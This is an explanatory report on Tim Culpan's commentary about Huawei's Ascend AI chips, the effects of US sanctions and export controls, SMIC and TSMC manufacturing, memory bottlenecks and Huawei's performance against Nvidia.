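# Tim Culpan on Huawei's Ascend AI chips and the effects of US sanctions

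## Who is Tim Culpan, and what are the sanctions on Huawei?

Tim Culpan is a technology columnist who has lived in Taipei for about 25 years and writes mainly about semiconductors and the companies that make them. He often writes about Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and phones that has also become China's main maker of AI chips. Since 2019 the US government has restricted what Huawei can buy, first by targeting the company and later by limiting what anyone may sell to China. Culpan wrote about the risk of such a cut-off some months before it happened.

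### A columnist in Taipei

Culpan was a reporter at Bloomberg News from 2006 to 2016 and a columnist at Bloomberg Opinion from 2016 to 2024, according to Ghost Island Media, a podcast producer that interviewed him in 2026. He now publishes a newsletter, Culpium, and has a podcast, Supply Chained. Since March 2026 he has also compiled an index of the monthly revenue of 35 companies that supply AI hardware. The supply chain he describes includes giant chip factories as well as firms that once made drawer slides for filing cabinets and now make them for servers.

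Culpan's newsletter, Culpium, dates from late 2024. When it returned after a break that took up most of 2025, he told readers to expect some exclusive news, analysis backed by data or examples, a good deal about Taiwan, and occasional investigations, but no reworked press releases. It was free to read, though he expected to charge at some point. Culpan labels most posts either Exclusive or Opinion. The label matters because readers can check an opinion post against public evidence, but his exclusives can rely on unnamed sources, so readers have to trust his record.

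Little of this is about Huawei. Culpan wrote at least four Bloomberg columns about the company, including ones from December 2018, August 2020 and September 2023. None of the twenty columns that The Japan Times reprinted between July 2021 and January 2023 has Huawei in its headline, although several take an unfavorable view of China's chip industry. One, from August 2022, was headlined "China has painted itself into a semiconductor corner".

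Culpan's posts on Culpium usually mention Huawei while covering other companies. *TSMC to Make Chips for Cryptominer Bitdeer at New US Fab*, an exclusive from January 2025, mentions in passing that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made chips for Huawei through an intermediary called Sophgo. A later opinion post about Nvidia contains his most direct statement on whether sanctions helped Huawei. These posts are short, respond to that week's news, and do not offer a full study of the company. He has no known column on any individual model of Ascend, Huawei's line of AI chips, so evidence on how well those chips perform has to come from other sources.

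### Who makes what

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, and many companies help make one. Nvidia and AMD, the best-known American chip designers in this business, leave the manufacturing to others. HiSilicon, Huawei's chip unit, designs chips for Huawei and has relied on design software from two American companies, Cadence and Synopsys.

The finished design goes to a foundry, which China Leadership Monitor defines as a firm that manufactures chips but does not design them. TSMC is the world's leading foundry, and Shanghai-based SMIC is the largest in China. The foundry prints the circuits onto a slice of silicon and cuts the slice into individual pieces, called dies. TSMC or a specialist such as ASE then packages the dies. Culpan explained to Ghost Island Media that the chip then goes into a module, onto a circuit board, and into a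 server drawer and a rack. Taiwanese companies can do nearly all of these steps.

Foundries call each generation of their manufacturing process a node, with names like 7nm and 5nm. The number once referred to the size of a feature on the chip but now only labels the generation. A smaller number means more transistors fit into the same area and each calculation uses less power. Bloomberg News reported in June 2020 that SMIC and its local peers typically operated two generations behind TSMC. Culpan did not write that article, which the South African site TechCentral reprinted.

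Much of that gap is due to lithography, the step in which a machine uses light to print the circuit pattern. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light (DUV). The newest use extreme ultraviolet (EUV), whose much shorter wavelength can draw finer lines in a single pass. Only the Dutch company ASML sells complete EUV machines, and China cannot buy them. *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces this to an informal agreement between the first Trump administration and the Dutch government in early 2020. Industry sources told CSIS that ASML was then about to ship EUV machines to China.

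Older machines can produce finer detail than their specifications suggest if the foundry exposes the silicon four or more times, in overlapping patterns, instead of once. Culpan explained this, with help from Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, in his September 2023 column, which TechCentral reprinted. The technique requires four sets of tools instead of one and slows output. Culpan thought the extra expense marginal for a manufacturer that ran its production well. CSIS put more weight on EUV's advantages in reliability, speed and scale, and therefore in cost. Both accept that foundries can make 7nm chips without EUV, since TSMC was mass-producing them by 2018 on DUV machines alone. Without EUV, though, a foundry has no affordable way to make chips at more advanced nodes.

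Running a large AI model requires moving huge amounts of data between memory and processor, and ordinary memory chips are too slow to keep a fast processor supplied. Manufacturers therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory dies and placed right beside the processor. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, identified HBM in 2026 as the main bottleneck in Huawei's production. The US bars exports of HBM3e, an advanced version, to China as a separate product. But the Council on Foreign Relations points out that the same memory is in Nvidia's H200, an accelerator that President Trump later decided to let Nvidia sell in China.

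Finally, most AI developers write software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. In Culpium's *Steelmanning Trump's Backflip on Nvidia Sales to China*, Culpan describes whole AI systems built around it. He writes that developers can move to other chips but lose much of the power and efficiency. A Chinese company that switches from Nvidia to Ascend has to adapt its software as well as buy the hardware.

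### Huawei before the cut-off

Huawei set up HiSilicon in 2004. By the end of the 2010s, the unit was designing Kirin chips for phones, Kunpeng chips for servers and Ascend chips for AI, and doing it very well. CSIS notes that in late 2018 only Apple and Huawei sold phones with 7nm processors. Both companies designed their own chips and hired TSMC to make them. Huawei sold 240 million phones in 2019.

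The first Ascend 910, which Huawei launched that same year, was also made in Taiwan. Huawei designed the accelerator and TSMC manufactured it, the same arrangement Nvidia uses. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* describes a large package containing the AI processor, a second die for input and output, and four stacks of HBM. In his August 2020 column, which TechCentral also carried, Culpan called TSMC Huawei's "chief supplier". Huawei's phones, network equipment and AI plans all depended on TSMC.

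Huawei's managers knew the company could lose access to American chips. Fortune (2019) reported that the company said it had been stockpiling chips since before a US embargo brought its Chinese rival ZTE to a standstill in 2018, though analysts thought the stockpile would last only three months. In a letter quoted by Sixth Tone, HiSilicon's president, He Tingbo, wrote that the unit had spent years preparing for a day when American chips would be "unobtainable" and had now secured the supply of most products. That claim was fair for chip design but much weaker for manufacturing, because HiSilicon's replacement chips still had to be made in foreign factories full of American machines.

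### Restrictions on one company

In December 2018, shortly after Huawei's chief financial officer, Meng Wanzhou, was arrested in Vancouver, Culpan warned in a column reprinted by TechCentral that the US might go on to block sales of components to the company. Most of the column is about how Beijing could retaliate. He imagines an engineer for an American brand whose visa renewal takes weeks while inspectors shut the factory over a rusty pipe. He also wrote that China was steadily replacing foreign components with its own, while the US had no comparable substitute for Chinese factories.

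In May 2019, the US Commerce Department put Huawei and 67 of its affiliates on the Entity List, its register of organisations that may receive US technology only under licence. The department still approved 113 licences, worth $61 billion, for companies that wanted to supply Huawei between November 2020 and April 2021, according to a Reuters analysis cited by CSIS.

CSIS describes the listing as a punishment for Huawei selling technology to Iran in breach of US sanctions, lying to officials about it and destroying evidence. The US government was also worried more broadly about Huawei's role in 5G networks. AI had little to do with the original decision, and the government turned its attention to Huawei's ability to design chips and get them made only later. The legal case took much longer than the trade measures. *Huawei convicted of fraud, IP theft, but not organised crime* (Le Maistre,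 2026) reports that a US jury found the company guilty in November 2026 on multiple counts, including fraud, conspiracy to steal trade secrets and sanctions violations.

The 2019 listing still let Huawei get many chips, because it covered American goods and many chips sold by American companies were made abroad. Intel, Qualcomm and Xilinx kept supplying Huawei. HiSilicon also designed replacements for American chips and had foreign foundries make them. Industry sources told CSIS that the real reason American suppliers were losing money was that Huawei was now buying from itself.

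The department responded with the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology. If a Taiwanese company uses American machines or design software to make a chip for a Chinese customer, the rule can subject the sale to US controls. All advanced foundries use such tools. Two revisions aimed at Huawei in 2020 cut the company off from TSMC. Culpan wrote about the second revision immediately. In the version BusinessLIVE published as *Trump’s new move on Huawei invites Beijing retaliation* (2020), he reminded readers that he had long predicted the technology industry would split into two camps.

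### Restrictions on a whole country

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration imposed new controls on all of China, whoever the buyer was. They covered advanced AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips.

The first part was meant to keep China's AI developers from getting the best processors, which in practice meant Nvidia's. Culpan has some sympathy with that aim. When Trump later loosened the restrictions, Culpan wrote in Culpium that it was a mistake to make "such powerful digital weapons" available to America's largest adversary.

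The second part was meant to reverse China's progress in chipmaking, not just slow it. According to CSIS, the administration wanted to push the industry back to a level less advanced than 14nm-class production by forcing companies such as SMIC to shut their advanced lines or convert them to older products. So the rules covered spare parts, software updates, maintenance and expert advice as well as new machines. Culpan's September 2023 column puts the threshold at tools able to make processors at 16nm or below. (TSMC sells this generation as 16nm and SMIC sells it as 14nm.) Japan and the Netherlands, the other big exporters of such equipment, agreed to follow.

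There was good reason to think this would hurt. Industry experts told CSIS in 2023 that all of China's equipment makers together could produce less than a tenth of the types of advanced tool that a 7nm factory needs. The Chinese memory maker YMTC had to drop plans for a new product. But SMIC kept advancing, and in August 2023 Huawei put a SMIC-made 7nm processor in its Mate 60 Pro phone.

### Slow or spur?

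The 2022 controls both hurt and helped Huawei's AI business. They made it harder for SMIC to manufacture Ascend chips, but they also kept Nvidia's best products from Huawei's Chinese customers. Since what he calls "the Huawei saga", Culpan has been arguing about whether the restrictions as a whole slowed Huawei or spurred it.

In his Culpium post on Nvidia, Culpan wrote out the strongest version of the other side's case, borrowing heavily from the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. It argues that if ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent cannot buy from Nvidia, they will buy from Huawei and other local suppliers, which will spend the money on research and factories and close the gap. Huawei's leadership has readily agreed. Udinmwen (2026), in *Huawei executive credits bans for accelerating domestic chip independence*, reports that a Huawei chairman thanked the US government for the growth of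 China's chip industry, a compliment that also makes the sanctions look foolish.

Culpan says it is "simply not true" that sanctions spurred China to develop its own chips. He argues that China had already spent hundreds of billions of dollars on semiconductors over at least a quarter of a century and needed no further encouragement, so cutting it off from better technology "can only stifle" the effort. This is a strong reply to the idea that sanctions gave China a motive, but a weaker one to the point about money, because a government can want a domestic chip industry for decades without its companies winning the orders that pay for one. Huawei's progress since 2019 doesn't settle the matter either, because the company was already improving quickly while TSMC made its chips. The harder but more relevant comparison is between Huawei's actual progress and the progress it would have made if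 TSMC had kept making its chips.

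## What did losing TSMC do to Huawei?

In May 2020 the US government barred foundries, including TSMC, from making chips that Huawei had designed, and in August it extended the ban to other companies' chips. Culpan thought the August rule could kill Huawei. The company survived, but it lost most of its phone business and relied on stockpiled chips for about three years. When it returned to 5G phones in 2023, SMIC made the processor.

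### Two rules in three months

The Commerce Department issued its first rule on 15 May 2020, a year after it put Huawei on the Entity List. The lawyers Capobianco, Dukic and colleagues (2020) explained in *BIS Expands Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule With Regard to Huawei* that the rule covered chip designs that Huawei or a listed affiliate such as HiSilicon had produced with controlled American software or technology. It also covered chips that foreign foundries made from those designs using American equipment. Foundries could keep shipping certain items already in production until 14 September, according to the law firm Thompson Hine.

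TechCentral's *US’s surgical strike on HiSilicon threatens to cripple Huawei* (2020) describes a "state of emergency" on Huawei's campus that June. People familiar with the matter expected the company's supplies of some chips for telecoms equipment to run out by early 2021.

The May rule depended on who had designed a chip, so Huawei could still buy phone processors from MediaTek, a Taiwanese company that designs its own and has TSMC make them. Culpan wrote that MediaTek quickly became the biggest supplier of key 5G phone components. This looked to him like a kind of win-win, because Washington had curbed Huawei's chip design, Taiwan was earning more and Huawei could still sell phones. The May rule was still enough to end TSMC's legal production of Ascend chips, because they are HiSilicon designs.

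On 17 August the department closed the gap by extending the rule to any chip made with US software or technology, regardless of who designed it, if Huawei was going to use it or was a party to the sale. Suppliers now needed a special licence even for off-the-shelf chips, TechCentral reported. The government also blacklisted 38 more Huawei affiliates in 21 countries, bringing the total to 152 by TechCentral's count. TSMC gave up its second-largest customer, according to Asia Society's *The U.S. Shouldn’t Make Its Semiconductor Policy All About China*.

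### "It threatens to kill the company"

Culpan's response appeared the next day, and TechCentral ran it under the headline "Trump just took the nuclear option on Huawei". He wrote that the new rule threatened to kill the company. Dozens of steps in making a chip rely on American technology, from the design software to the factory equipment. He argued that any chip company would struggle if it lost one American supplier, and that losing all of them would be like having its oxygen cut off. On a strict reading, the rule might even forbid a supplier to use PCs with Windows and Intel processors.

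Culpan wrote that Huawei "might, just might" put together a patchwork of suppliers that used no US technology. But it would be far inferior to what Huawei's competitors had, and every company involved, including the Chinese ones, would be afraid of breaking the rules. It would also take time, "which China doesn't have". If Huawei spent a year reorganising how it designed and developed chips, Qualcomm, Apple, TSMC and Samsung would move ahead in the meantime.

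Culpan expected Beijing to retaliate, but not with technology, because it had none to fight with. He pointed instead to China's hold on much of the electronics supply chain, the size of its economy and its $1.1 trillion of US Treasury securities. He quoted Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, who had said in March that the government would not let Huawei "be slaughtered on a chopping board". (Xu is also the chairman who later thanked the US government, as Udinmwen reported.)

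Culpan also wrote in the column that a missile was heading toward Huawei but might not land. The US could still grant licences, the two governments had a trade deal to negotiate, and the November election might bring in a different president.

Others were as gloomy that week. Fortune (2020) quoted a judgement that Huawei was "probably finished as a maker of 5G network equipment and smartphones" once its inventories ran out. It also cited The Economist's view that Chinese chipmakers were years behind and might not want to risk US sanctions by helping Huawei.

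### Living off the stockpile

The May rule did not cover foreign-made chips that HiSilicon had not designed, and CSIS describes "a massive stockpiling effort" by Huawei before the August rule stopped it. Huawei then rationed its chips, keeping them for network equipment and premium phones. It sold its line of Intel-based servers and most of its consumer phone business, which became a separate company called Honor.

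The damage was still severe. Huawei's revenue fell 28.5% between 2020 and 2021. Early in 2023 the company told investors it hoped to sell 30 million phones that year, 88% fewer than in 2019. Both figures somewhat overstate the loss of customers, because Huawei had sold its Honor business, which kept selling phones under its own name. But Huawei is unlikely to have sold Honor if it had had enough chips.

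Huawei lost phone sales to its competitors. In *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, Patel, Ahmad and Xie (SemiAnalysis, 2023) estimated that Apple gained 35 to 45 million iPhone sales from the ban. About 190 million Huawei phone processors a year disappeared from the market, and other Chinese phone brands filled the gap with chips from Qualcomm and MediaTek. MediaTek therefore benefited from the ban even though it lost Huawei as a customer in August 2020.

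### SMIC as the replacement

For new chips of its own design, Huawei turned to SMIC. The US government put SMIC on the Entity List too, in December 2020, to keep it from making chips at 10nm or below. But the licensing policy set a presumption of denial only for items "uniquely required" for those chips, and hardly any machines are. Industry sources told CSIS that a foundry moving between 14nm and 10nm can sometimes reuse more than 90% of its equipment. The policy also didn't cover many machines that American companies built in Singapore or Malaysia. Between November 2020 and April 2021, the Commerce Department approved 188 licences for SMIC's suppliers, worth nearly $42 billion, though after August 2021 it usually refused applications for SMIC's most advanced plants.

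SMIC was selling 7nm chips for mining cryptocurrency by July 2022. These are simpler to make than phone processors because they lack the dense memory circuits. CSIS thought SMIC still needed practice rather than more machines. SMIC had been working on an improved 7nm process, N+2, since at least early 2020, when TSMC was still making Huawei's chips.

Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro on 29 August 2023, while the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, was visiting China. TechInsights, a consultancy that takes electronics apart to study them, opened one up for Bloomberg News and found the Kirin 9000S, a HiSilicon processor that SMIC had made on N+2, with a 5G modem on the same die. TechInsights' *SMIC's Next Generation Process* explains that such a teardown reveals the structures, materials and dimensions in a chip but can't identify the machines that made them. Bloomberg News reported that SMIC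 had used ASML's DUV equipment, according to the Taipei Times.

### What 7nm cost without EUV

SMIC reached 7nm by using repeated exposures, each of which had to line up with the ones before it. Every exposure was another chance to ruin the chip, so the important number is the yield, the share of chips that work.

Some commentators put SMIC's yield at only 10%. Patel and colleagues called that nonsense. Citing sources in China, they reported about 0.14 defects per square centimetre, roughly twice the rate of TSMC's 5nm and 6nm processes. They admitted the defect figure was hearsay. But the circuits in TechInsights' images looked clean, and phones with the chip varied little in performance, which suggested Huawei didn't have to accept poor chips to get enough of them.

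If defects fall at random, the expected yield is about e<sup>−DA</sup>, where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area in square centimetres. If D is 0.14, about 87% of chips with an area of 1 cm² would work, but only about a third of chips with an area of 8 cm², close to the size of Nvidia's largest AI dies. Designers can rescue some faulty chips by switching off the damaged parts, but a process that is good enough for phones can still be expensive for AI. SemiAnalysis reports that SMIC also makes dies for the Ascend 910B on 7nm-class technology.

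Patel and colleagues did not expect the cost to stop China. They calculated that making 5nm chips without EUV would raise lithography costs by 55% to 60%. But lithography is only about 30% of the total processing cost, so the total would rise by about 20%, plus whatever SMIC lost in yield. They thought government subsidies could cover that.

They were just as confident about volume. They had heard that SMIC's first 7nm factory would have 15 advanced DUV machines by mid-2024, and they thought it could easily process 30,000 wafers a month (a wafer is the round slice of silicon that a foundry cuts into dies). They assumed 60 layers per wafer and 165 layers an hour from each machine, which gives almost exactly 30,000 wafers a month, but only if all 15 machines run nonstop. But both assumptions were cautious, since only about 40 of the layers need the best machines and ASML advertises twice that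 speed.

### Had the controls failed?

Culpan's September 2023 column took a position between the two loudest views of Huawei's Mate 60 Pro. He thought the rules on chipmaking tools had failed to achieve their aim. In a passage quoted in Noahpinion's *Who's afraid of the Huawei Mate 60 Pro?*, he compared them to a ban on jet engines above a certain speed that ignores the option of using four engines instead of one. Four may be wasteful, he wrote, but "a sanctioned actor will get innovative". Still, China was paying more for a worse process, and he concluded that success was "painted in shades of gray".

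Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis were much blunter, writing that the controls were "failing" and that SMIC was telling suppliers it wanted tools for older 28nm chips, then using them for 7nm. But they thought the US and its allies could stop China's chip industry "in its tracks" by restricting more machines and materials. They considered the rules too weak, which is close to Culpan's point about the tools, though he gave more weight to how much the controls were hurting China.

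Raimondo defended the policy at a congressional hearing on 19 September. She said she was "upset" about the timing of the launch, but that the US had no evidence China could make such chips "at scale", according to Slashdot's *No Evidence That China Can Make Advanced Chips 'at Scale,' US Says*. Burn Lin, a former TSMC vice president who championed its lithography, disagreed. He thought SMIC should be able to reach even 5nm with the ASML machines it already had, the Taipei Times reported.

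Raimondo's argument soon looked weak. Huawei revised its 2023 projection to about 40 million phones, roughly half with the new processor, and analysts close to its suppliers reported that it expected to sell 60 million in 2024. These were forecasts, but 20 million processors is a lot for a process that supposedly could not produce at scale. Fortune (2024) reported in April that TechInsights had found another SMIC processor, the Kirin 9010, in Huawei's next phone, the Pura 70. So the Mate 60 Pro was not a one-off, though the newer chip was still 7nm.

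The phone was a poor test of the October 2022 controls because SMIC had done much of the development before they existed, and the allies joined late. War on the Rocks notes that Japan's rules took effect only in July 2023 and the Dutch rules in January 2024, so SMIC's access to DUV machines broke no US export control. Fuller (2023), in *Tech War or Phony War?*, found that American licensing was still "surprisingly loose" after October 2022. China had made little progress in replacing foreign equipment, but its chipmakers suffered less than expected because they could still buy so much of it. This supports Culpan's view of the tool rules better than it supports any claim that export controls cannot work.

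He was right about the cost too. Tom's Hardware later reported on how Chinese factories were upgrading their old ASML machines, and it expected DUV production to keep improving but stay well behind EUV on cost and efficiency.

### How good was the 2020 forecast?

Culpan was right that a replacement for TSMC would be slow to build and inferior. Huawei took three years to return to 5G phones, and its new processor was 7nm. Patel and colleagues point out that the company had already released a 5nm one made by TSMC. HiSilicon's design skill made up for some of the gap in manufacturing, since Patel and colleagues rated the Kirin 9000S level with Qualcomm chips that were only one or two years old.

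Culpan overestimated the danger to Huawei, mainly because he assumed its new suppliers would have to do without US technology. SMIC has always used US technology, like every other advanced foundry, and CSIS thinks Huawei most likely designed the Kirin 9000S with pirated American software. Culpan also underestimated how long Huawei could wait, since it had a stockpile and a network business to sustain it.

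Culpan was more accurate in an earlier column, *The Tech Cold War Has Begun*, from May 2019. Culpan (2019) predicted that China would waste a lot of money on its chip industry, but that given time, state funding would make local alternatives "viable, if not comparable to American technology", which is a fair description of the Kirin 9000S.

In August 2020, Culpan listed ways Huawei might cope with losing TSMC. Only licensing helped much, and it mostly gave Huawei access to less advanced chips. The change of president did not help, because the Biden administration kept all of Trump's chip restrictions and added its own.

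His prediction of retaliation is harder to judge. By September 2023 China was starting to ban iPhones in some government agencies, the sort of non-technological response he had in mind. But Noahpinion attributed the bans to China's confidence in its own phones, and they came three years after the rule he expected to provoke retaliation.

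## How good are Ascend chips, and who makes them?

Huawei designs the Ascend chips and relies on SMIC to make them, but TSMC made much of the silicon in the chips Huawei shipped up to 2025. Huawei's main chip of 2026 is specified to do about half as much arithmetic per second as an Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022. Huawei narrows the gap by wiring hundreds of chips together. It can't make up the rest by producing more chips, mainly because it can't get enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

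### A TSMC die in a Huawei chip

In October 2024 TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found a die that TSMC had made, four years after the US barred TSMC from making Huawei's designs. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments* reported that TSMC responded by cutting off a customer suspected of fronting for Huawei. The customer was Sophgo, a Chinese designer of AI chips for jobs such as video analysis.

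Sophgo said it had sent TSMC a detailed report proving it had "nothing to do with the Huawei investigation", according to heise online's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators*. The German site also doubted that Sophgo had a motive to supply Huawei, because it apparently shares a founder with Bitmain, a maker of cryptocurrency mining machines that depends on TSMC. But the physical evidence is hard to dismiss. People familiar with a US Commerce Department investigation said the chip Sophgo had ordered matched the one in the 910B, The Japan Times (2025) reported.

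Unnamed government officials cited in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* gave the lowest estimate of how many dies Huawei got this way, "more than 2 million". Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, put the number at nearly three million, and *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) put it at more than 2.9 million. Epoch AI values the purchases at roughly $500 million.

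The difference matters when working out how much SMIC contributed. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. A 910B has one of these dies and a 910C has two, so the finished chips contained about two million. CSIS heard that only 75% of 910Cs work after packaging. If that rate applied to all Ascends, Huawei used about 2.6 million dies. TSMC's 2.9 million could have covered nearly everything Huawei shipped. SMIC also made Ascend dies, so this is an upper limit on TSMC's share. But Huawei's AI business clearly depended on TSMC, a supplier it was supposed to have lost in 2020.

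MERICS's *Export control breach reveals China’s continuing struggle to produce high-end semiconductors* concludes from the affair that the controls had large loopholes and that Huawei needed the loopholes because SMIC couldn't make enough good chips. Both conclusions seem right.

In January 2025 the Commerce Department tried to close the loophole with the Foundry Rule, which allows foundries to make advanced chips only for approved designers. The loophole may still be partly open, as Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei has kept using shell companies to get networking chips and a server processor from TSMC.

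### Culpan on Sophgo and Bitdeer

Culpan published his exclusive about the mining company Bitdeer the same week the US put Sophgo on the Entity List. He wrote in Culpium that TSMC had been "caught" making chips for Huawei with Sophgo as the "cutout", a go-between that hides the real customer. He relied on research by Chiang Min-yen of DSET, a Taipei research institute, who had traced the connections between Bitmain, Sophgo and Huawei.

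Culpan reported that TSMC would start making chips for Bitdeer that quarter at its Arizona factory, which the US government had helped pay for. Six months earlier, TSMC had planned and then dropped similar work for Bitmain. Bitdeer is registered in Singapore, but it began as a division of Bitmain, and Bitmain co-founder Wu Jihan runs it. Chiang told Culpan that Bitmain and Sophgo had a pattern of using separate businesses to get around regulations.

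Culpan asked why TSMC would take the risk. Company insiders said part of the reason could be that mining companies bought wafers regardless of how many of the chips on them worked, which made them very profitable customers. TSMC neither confirmed nor denied the plan, but told him that it obeyed export controls and would investigate any sign of a problem. When TSMC reported its quarterly earnings, its chief executive, C.C. Wei, had argued that the company could tell harmless chips from the AI chips Washington worried about. "I believe him," Culpan wrote, but he pointed out that TSMC had just made chips for a Huawei front.

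Culpan wrote that Bitdeer had no clear connection to Huawei or any other banned company, and that Wu had left Bitmain partly because he didn't want to move into AI. He thought that TSMC deserved the benefit of the doubt "for now", but that its days of political neutrality were over. The article's claims about Sophgo are well supported, despite the company's denial. Its section on Bitdeer is a warning about that company's history, and relies on unnamed sources for the plan itself.

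### How many good dies SMIC can make

The 910B's die measures 666 mm², several times the size of a phone processor. About 80 fit on a wafer by CSIS's count, and a source told CSIS that only about 16 work fully, a yield of 20%. The Financial Times reported 40% in February 2025. CSIS's industry sources called that wrong, and CSIS suggests the newspaper's sources had counted partly faulty chips as good.

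If defects fall at random, a 20% yield on a die this size means about 0.24 defects per square centimetre. The rate of 0.14 that SemiAnalysis had heard from China in 2023 would give a yield of 39%, almost exactly the Financial Times figure. Neither defect rate is disastrous. When Nvidia moved to TSMC's 7nm process in 2020, about 41.5% of its dies were free of defects.

SMIC has also been adding capacity. CSIS reported that two other Chinese companies, SiEn and Pensun, bought American machines after promising to use them only for chips less advanced than 14nm, then sold them to SMIC. The extra machines let SMIC aim for 50,000 7nm wafers a month by the end of 2025, up from 20,000. At a 20% yield, 50,000 wafers would produce 800,000 good Ascend dies a month, enough for 400,000 910Cs before packaging losses. SMIC won't use all the wafers for Ascend chips because Huawei also needs phone processors.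 Even so, Patel and colleagues concluded in September 2025 that SMIC would soon stop being the bottleneck.

### Memory is the bottleneck

Each 910C needs eight stacks of HBM, and until recently Chinese companies made almost none. Huawei relied on a stockpile instead. The US plan to restrict HBM leaked in August 2024, and the government announced the controls on 2 December and required full compliance by the end of the month. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China in that last month. China ended up with 13 million stacks, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs.

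Patel and colleagues expected this stockpile to run out around the end of 2025. They expected Ascend production to fall after that, because China's main memory maker, CXMT, could supply only enough HBM for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs in 2026. They thought Ascend production could have passed five million without a memory shortage.

Production seems to have risen instead. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascends, nearly double the year before, and it splits them by the memory they use:

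| Chip | Estimated units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably not HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | What is left of the foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Patel and colleagues were close on Chinese HBM, which supports 240,000 chips in this estimate. But they were wrong to dismiss slower memory as unsuitable for leading AI models, because Huawei found a use for it. When an AI model answers a question, it first reads the whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory traffic. It then writes the answer piece by piece, which takes relatively little arithmetic but a lot of memory traffic. Huawei sells the 950PR, which uses the slower memory, for reading prompts and saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which writes the answers.

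The smuggling figure is speculative, as Epoch AI acknowledges. But it's small, and the main weakness in Huawei's position doesn't depend on it. The foreign stockpile should run out by the end of 2026, and Huawei will then need another source for the 910C's share of production.

### Huawei's chips against Nvidia's

Culpan has no known piece from 2025 or 2026 on how any particular Ascend chip performs. The closest is his Culpium post on selling Nvidia chips to China. In laying out the opposing case, he lists Huawei among local suppliers that are "not as good as Nvidia" but the best available, and he doesn't dispute that assessment.

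In the most useful test of the 910C, the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek reportedly found that the chip delivers about 60% of the performance of Nvidia's H100 for inference (running a finished model) and is unattractive for training new models. Epoch AI's production totals imply that, on paper, the 910C does about 80% of an H100's arithmetic. Software probably explains some of the difference, because CANN, Huawei's equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA, is much less mature. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train a model called R2 on Ascend chips, but they never completed a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

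The Ascend 950 is weaker still by this measure, performing one quadrillion operations a second (1 PFLOPS) on 8-bit numbers, about half the H100's rate. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire noted that Huawei's own published plans showed its next chip would be weaker than its current one. He thought Huawei might be struggling to make good chips in China, and that TSMC might have made most or even all of the 910Bs and 910Cs.

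Epoch AI's explanation is compatible with his. The 950 has two dies of about 400 mm², while the 910C has two of about 665 mm². At 0.24 defects per square centimetre, 38% of the smaller dies would work, compared with 20% of the larger ones. SMIC makes the 950 on a newer process, so its defect rate may differ. Huawei seems to have given up some performance in each chip to get many more chips from each wafer. It also added support for the way Nvidia's chips run programs, which should make it easier to move software over from them. Unlike the 910C, the 950 handles 8-bit numbers natively, so it may still be faster for models that can use them.

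Nvidia's B300, a successor to the H100, reaches 13.5 PFLOPS on 4-bit numbers, the coarsest format in common use for AI, while the 950 reaches 2. The 950DT comes closer on memory bandwidth, with half as much as the B300. Epoch AI guesses that it also costs about half as much, which would give the two chips about the same bandwidth per dollar. But Huawei recently raised the 950DT's price by 60%, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

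Huawei announced the Ascend 960 on 17 September 2026. It plans to release the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third (TechNode, *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode*, 2026). The 960DT is due three quarters earlier than originally planned (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026). It should reach 2 PFLOPS on 8-bit numbers and 4 PFLOPS on 4-bit numbers, double the 950. On paper, that would match Nvidia's H100 about four years after Nvidia started shipping it.

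The new date changes some forecasts. McGuire and Epoch AI both expected Nvidia's lead per chip to grow to about 17 times in 2027, but they used Huawei's old timetable, in which the 960 arrived at the end of that year. If the 960DT arrives on time and performs as promised, the lead for most of 2027 would be closer to nine times.

### Joining 384 weak chips

Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 of its 910C chips across 16 racks so they can work together on one job. Nvidia's equivalent, the NVL72, links 72 chips in a single rack.

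McGuire estimated that the best American chips of late 2025 were about five times as powerful as the 910C. By that estimate, an Nvidia rack of 72 chips is equivalent to 360 of Huawei's, so CloudMatrix, which has 384, is about 7% more powerful. Its lead in memory bandwidth is larger. A 910C moves about 3.2 terabytes a second and an Nvidia Blackwell chip moves 8, which gives CloudMatrix a total of roughly 1,230 terabytes a second and the Nvidia rack 576. Huawei can therefore match or beat Nvidia's system on paper, even though its individual chips are far worse.

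Huawei's approach takes more electricity and space. A buyer has to power and cool more than five Huawei chips for every Nvidia chip, and each calculation takes more energy because SMIC's manufacturing process is older. The links between chips also use a lot of power. Nvidia's chips sit close enough together to communicate over copper cables, but Huawei needs optical connections between racks, which draw more power and fail more often.

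When it announced the 960, Huawei said that new optical parts in a system of 4,096 chips would save more than 550 kilowatts compared with ordinary ones, or about 134 watts per chip. The ordinary parts must use at least that much. At the same rate, a 384-chip system would need over 50 kilowatts just to connect its chips, though this figure is rough because the two systems are wired differently. China can probably supply this power, since McGuire rates it as at least equal to the US in electricity generation.

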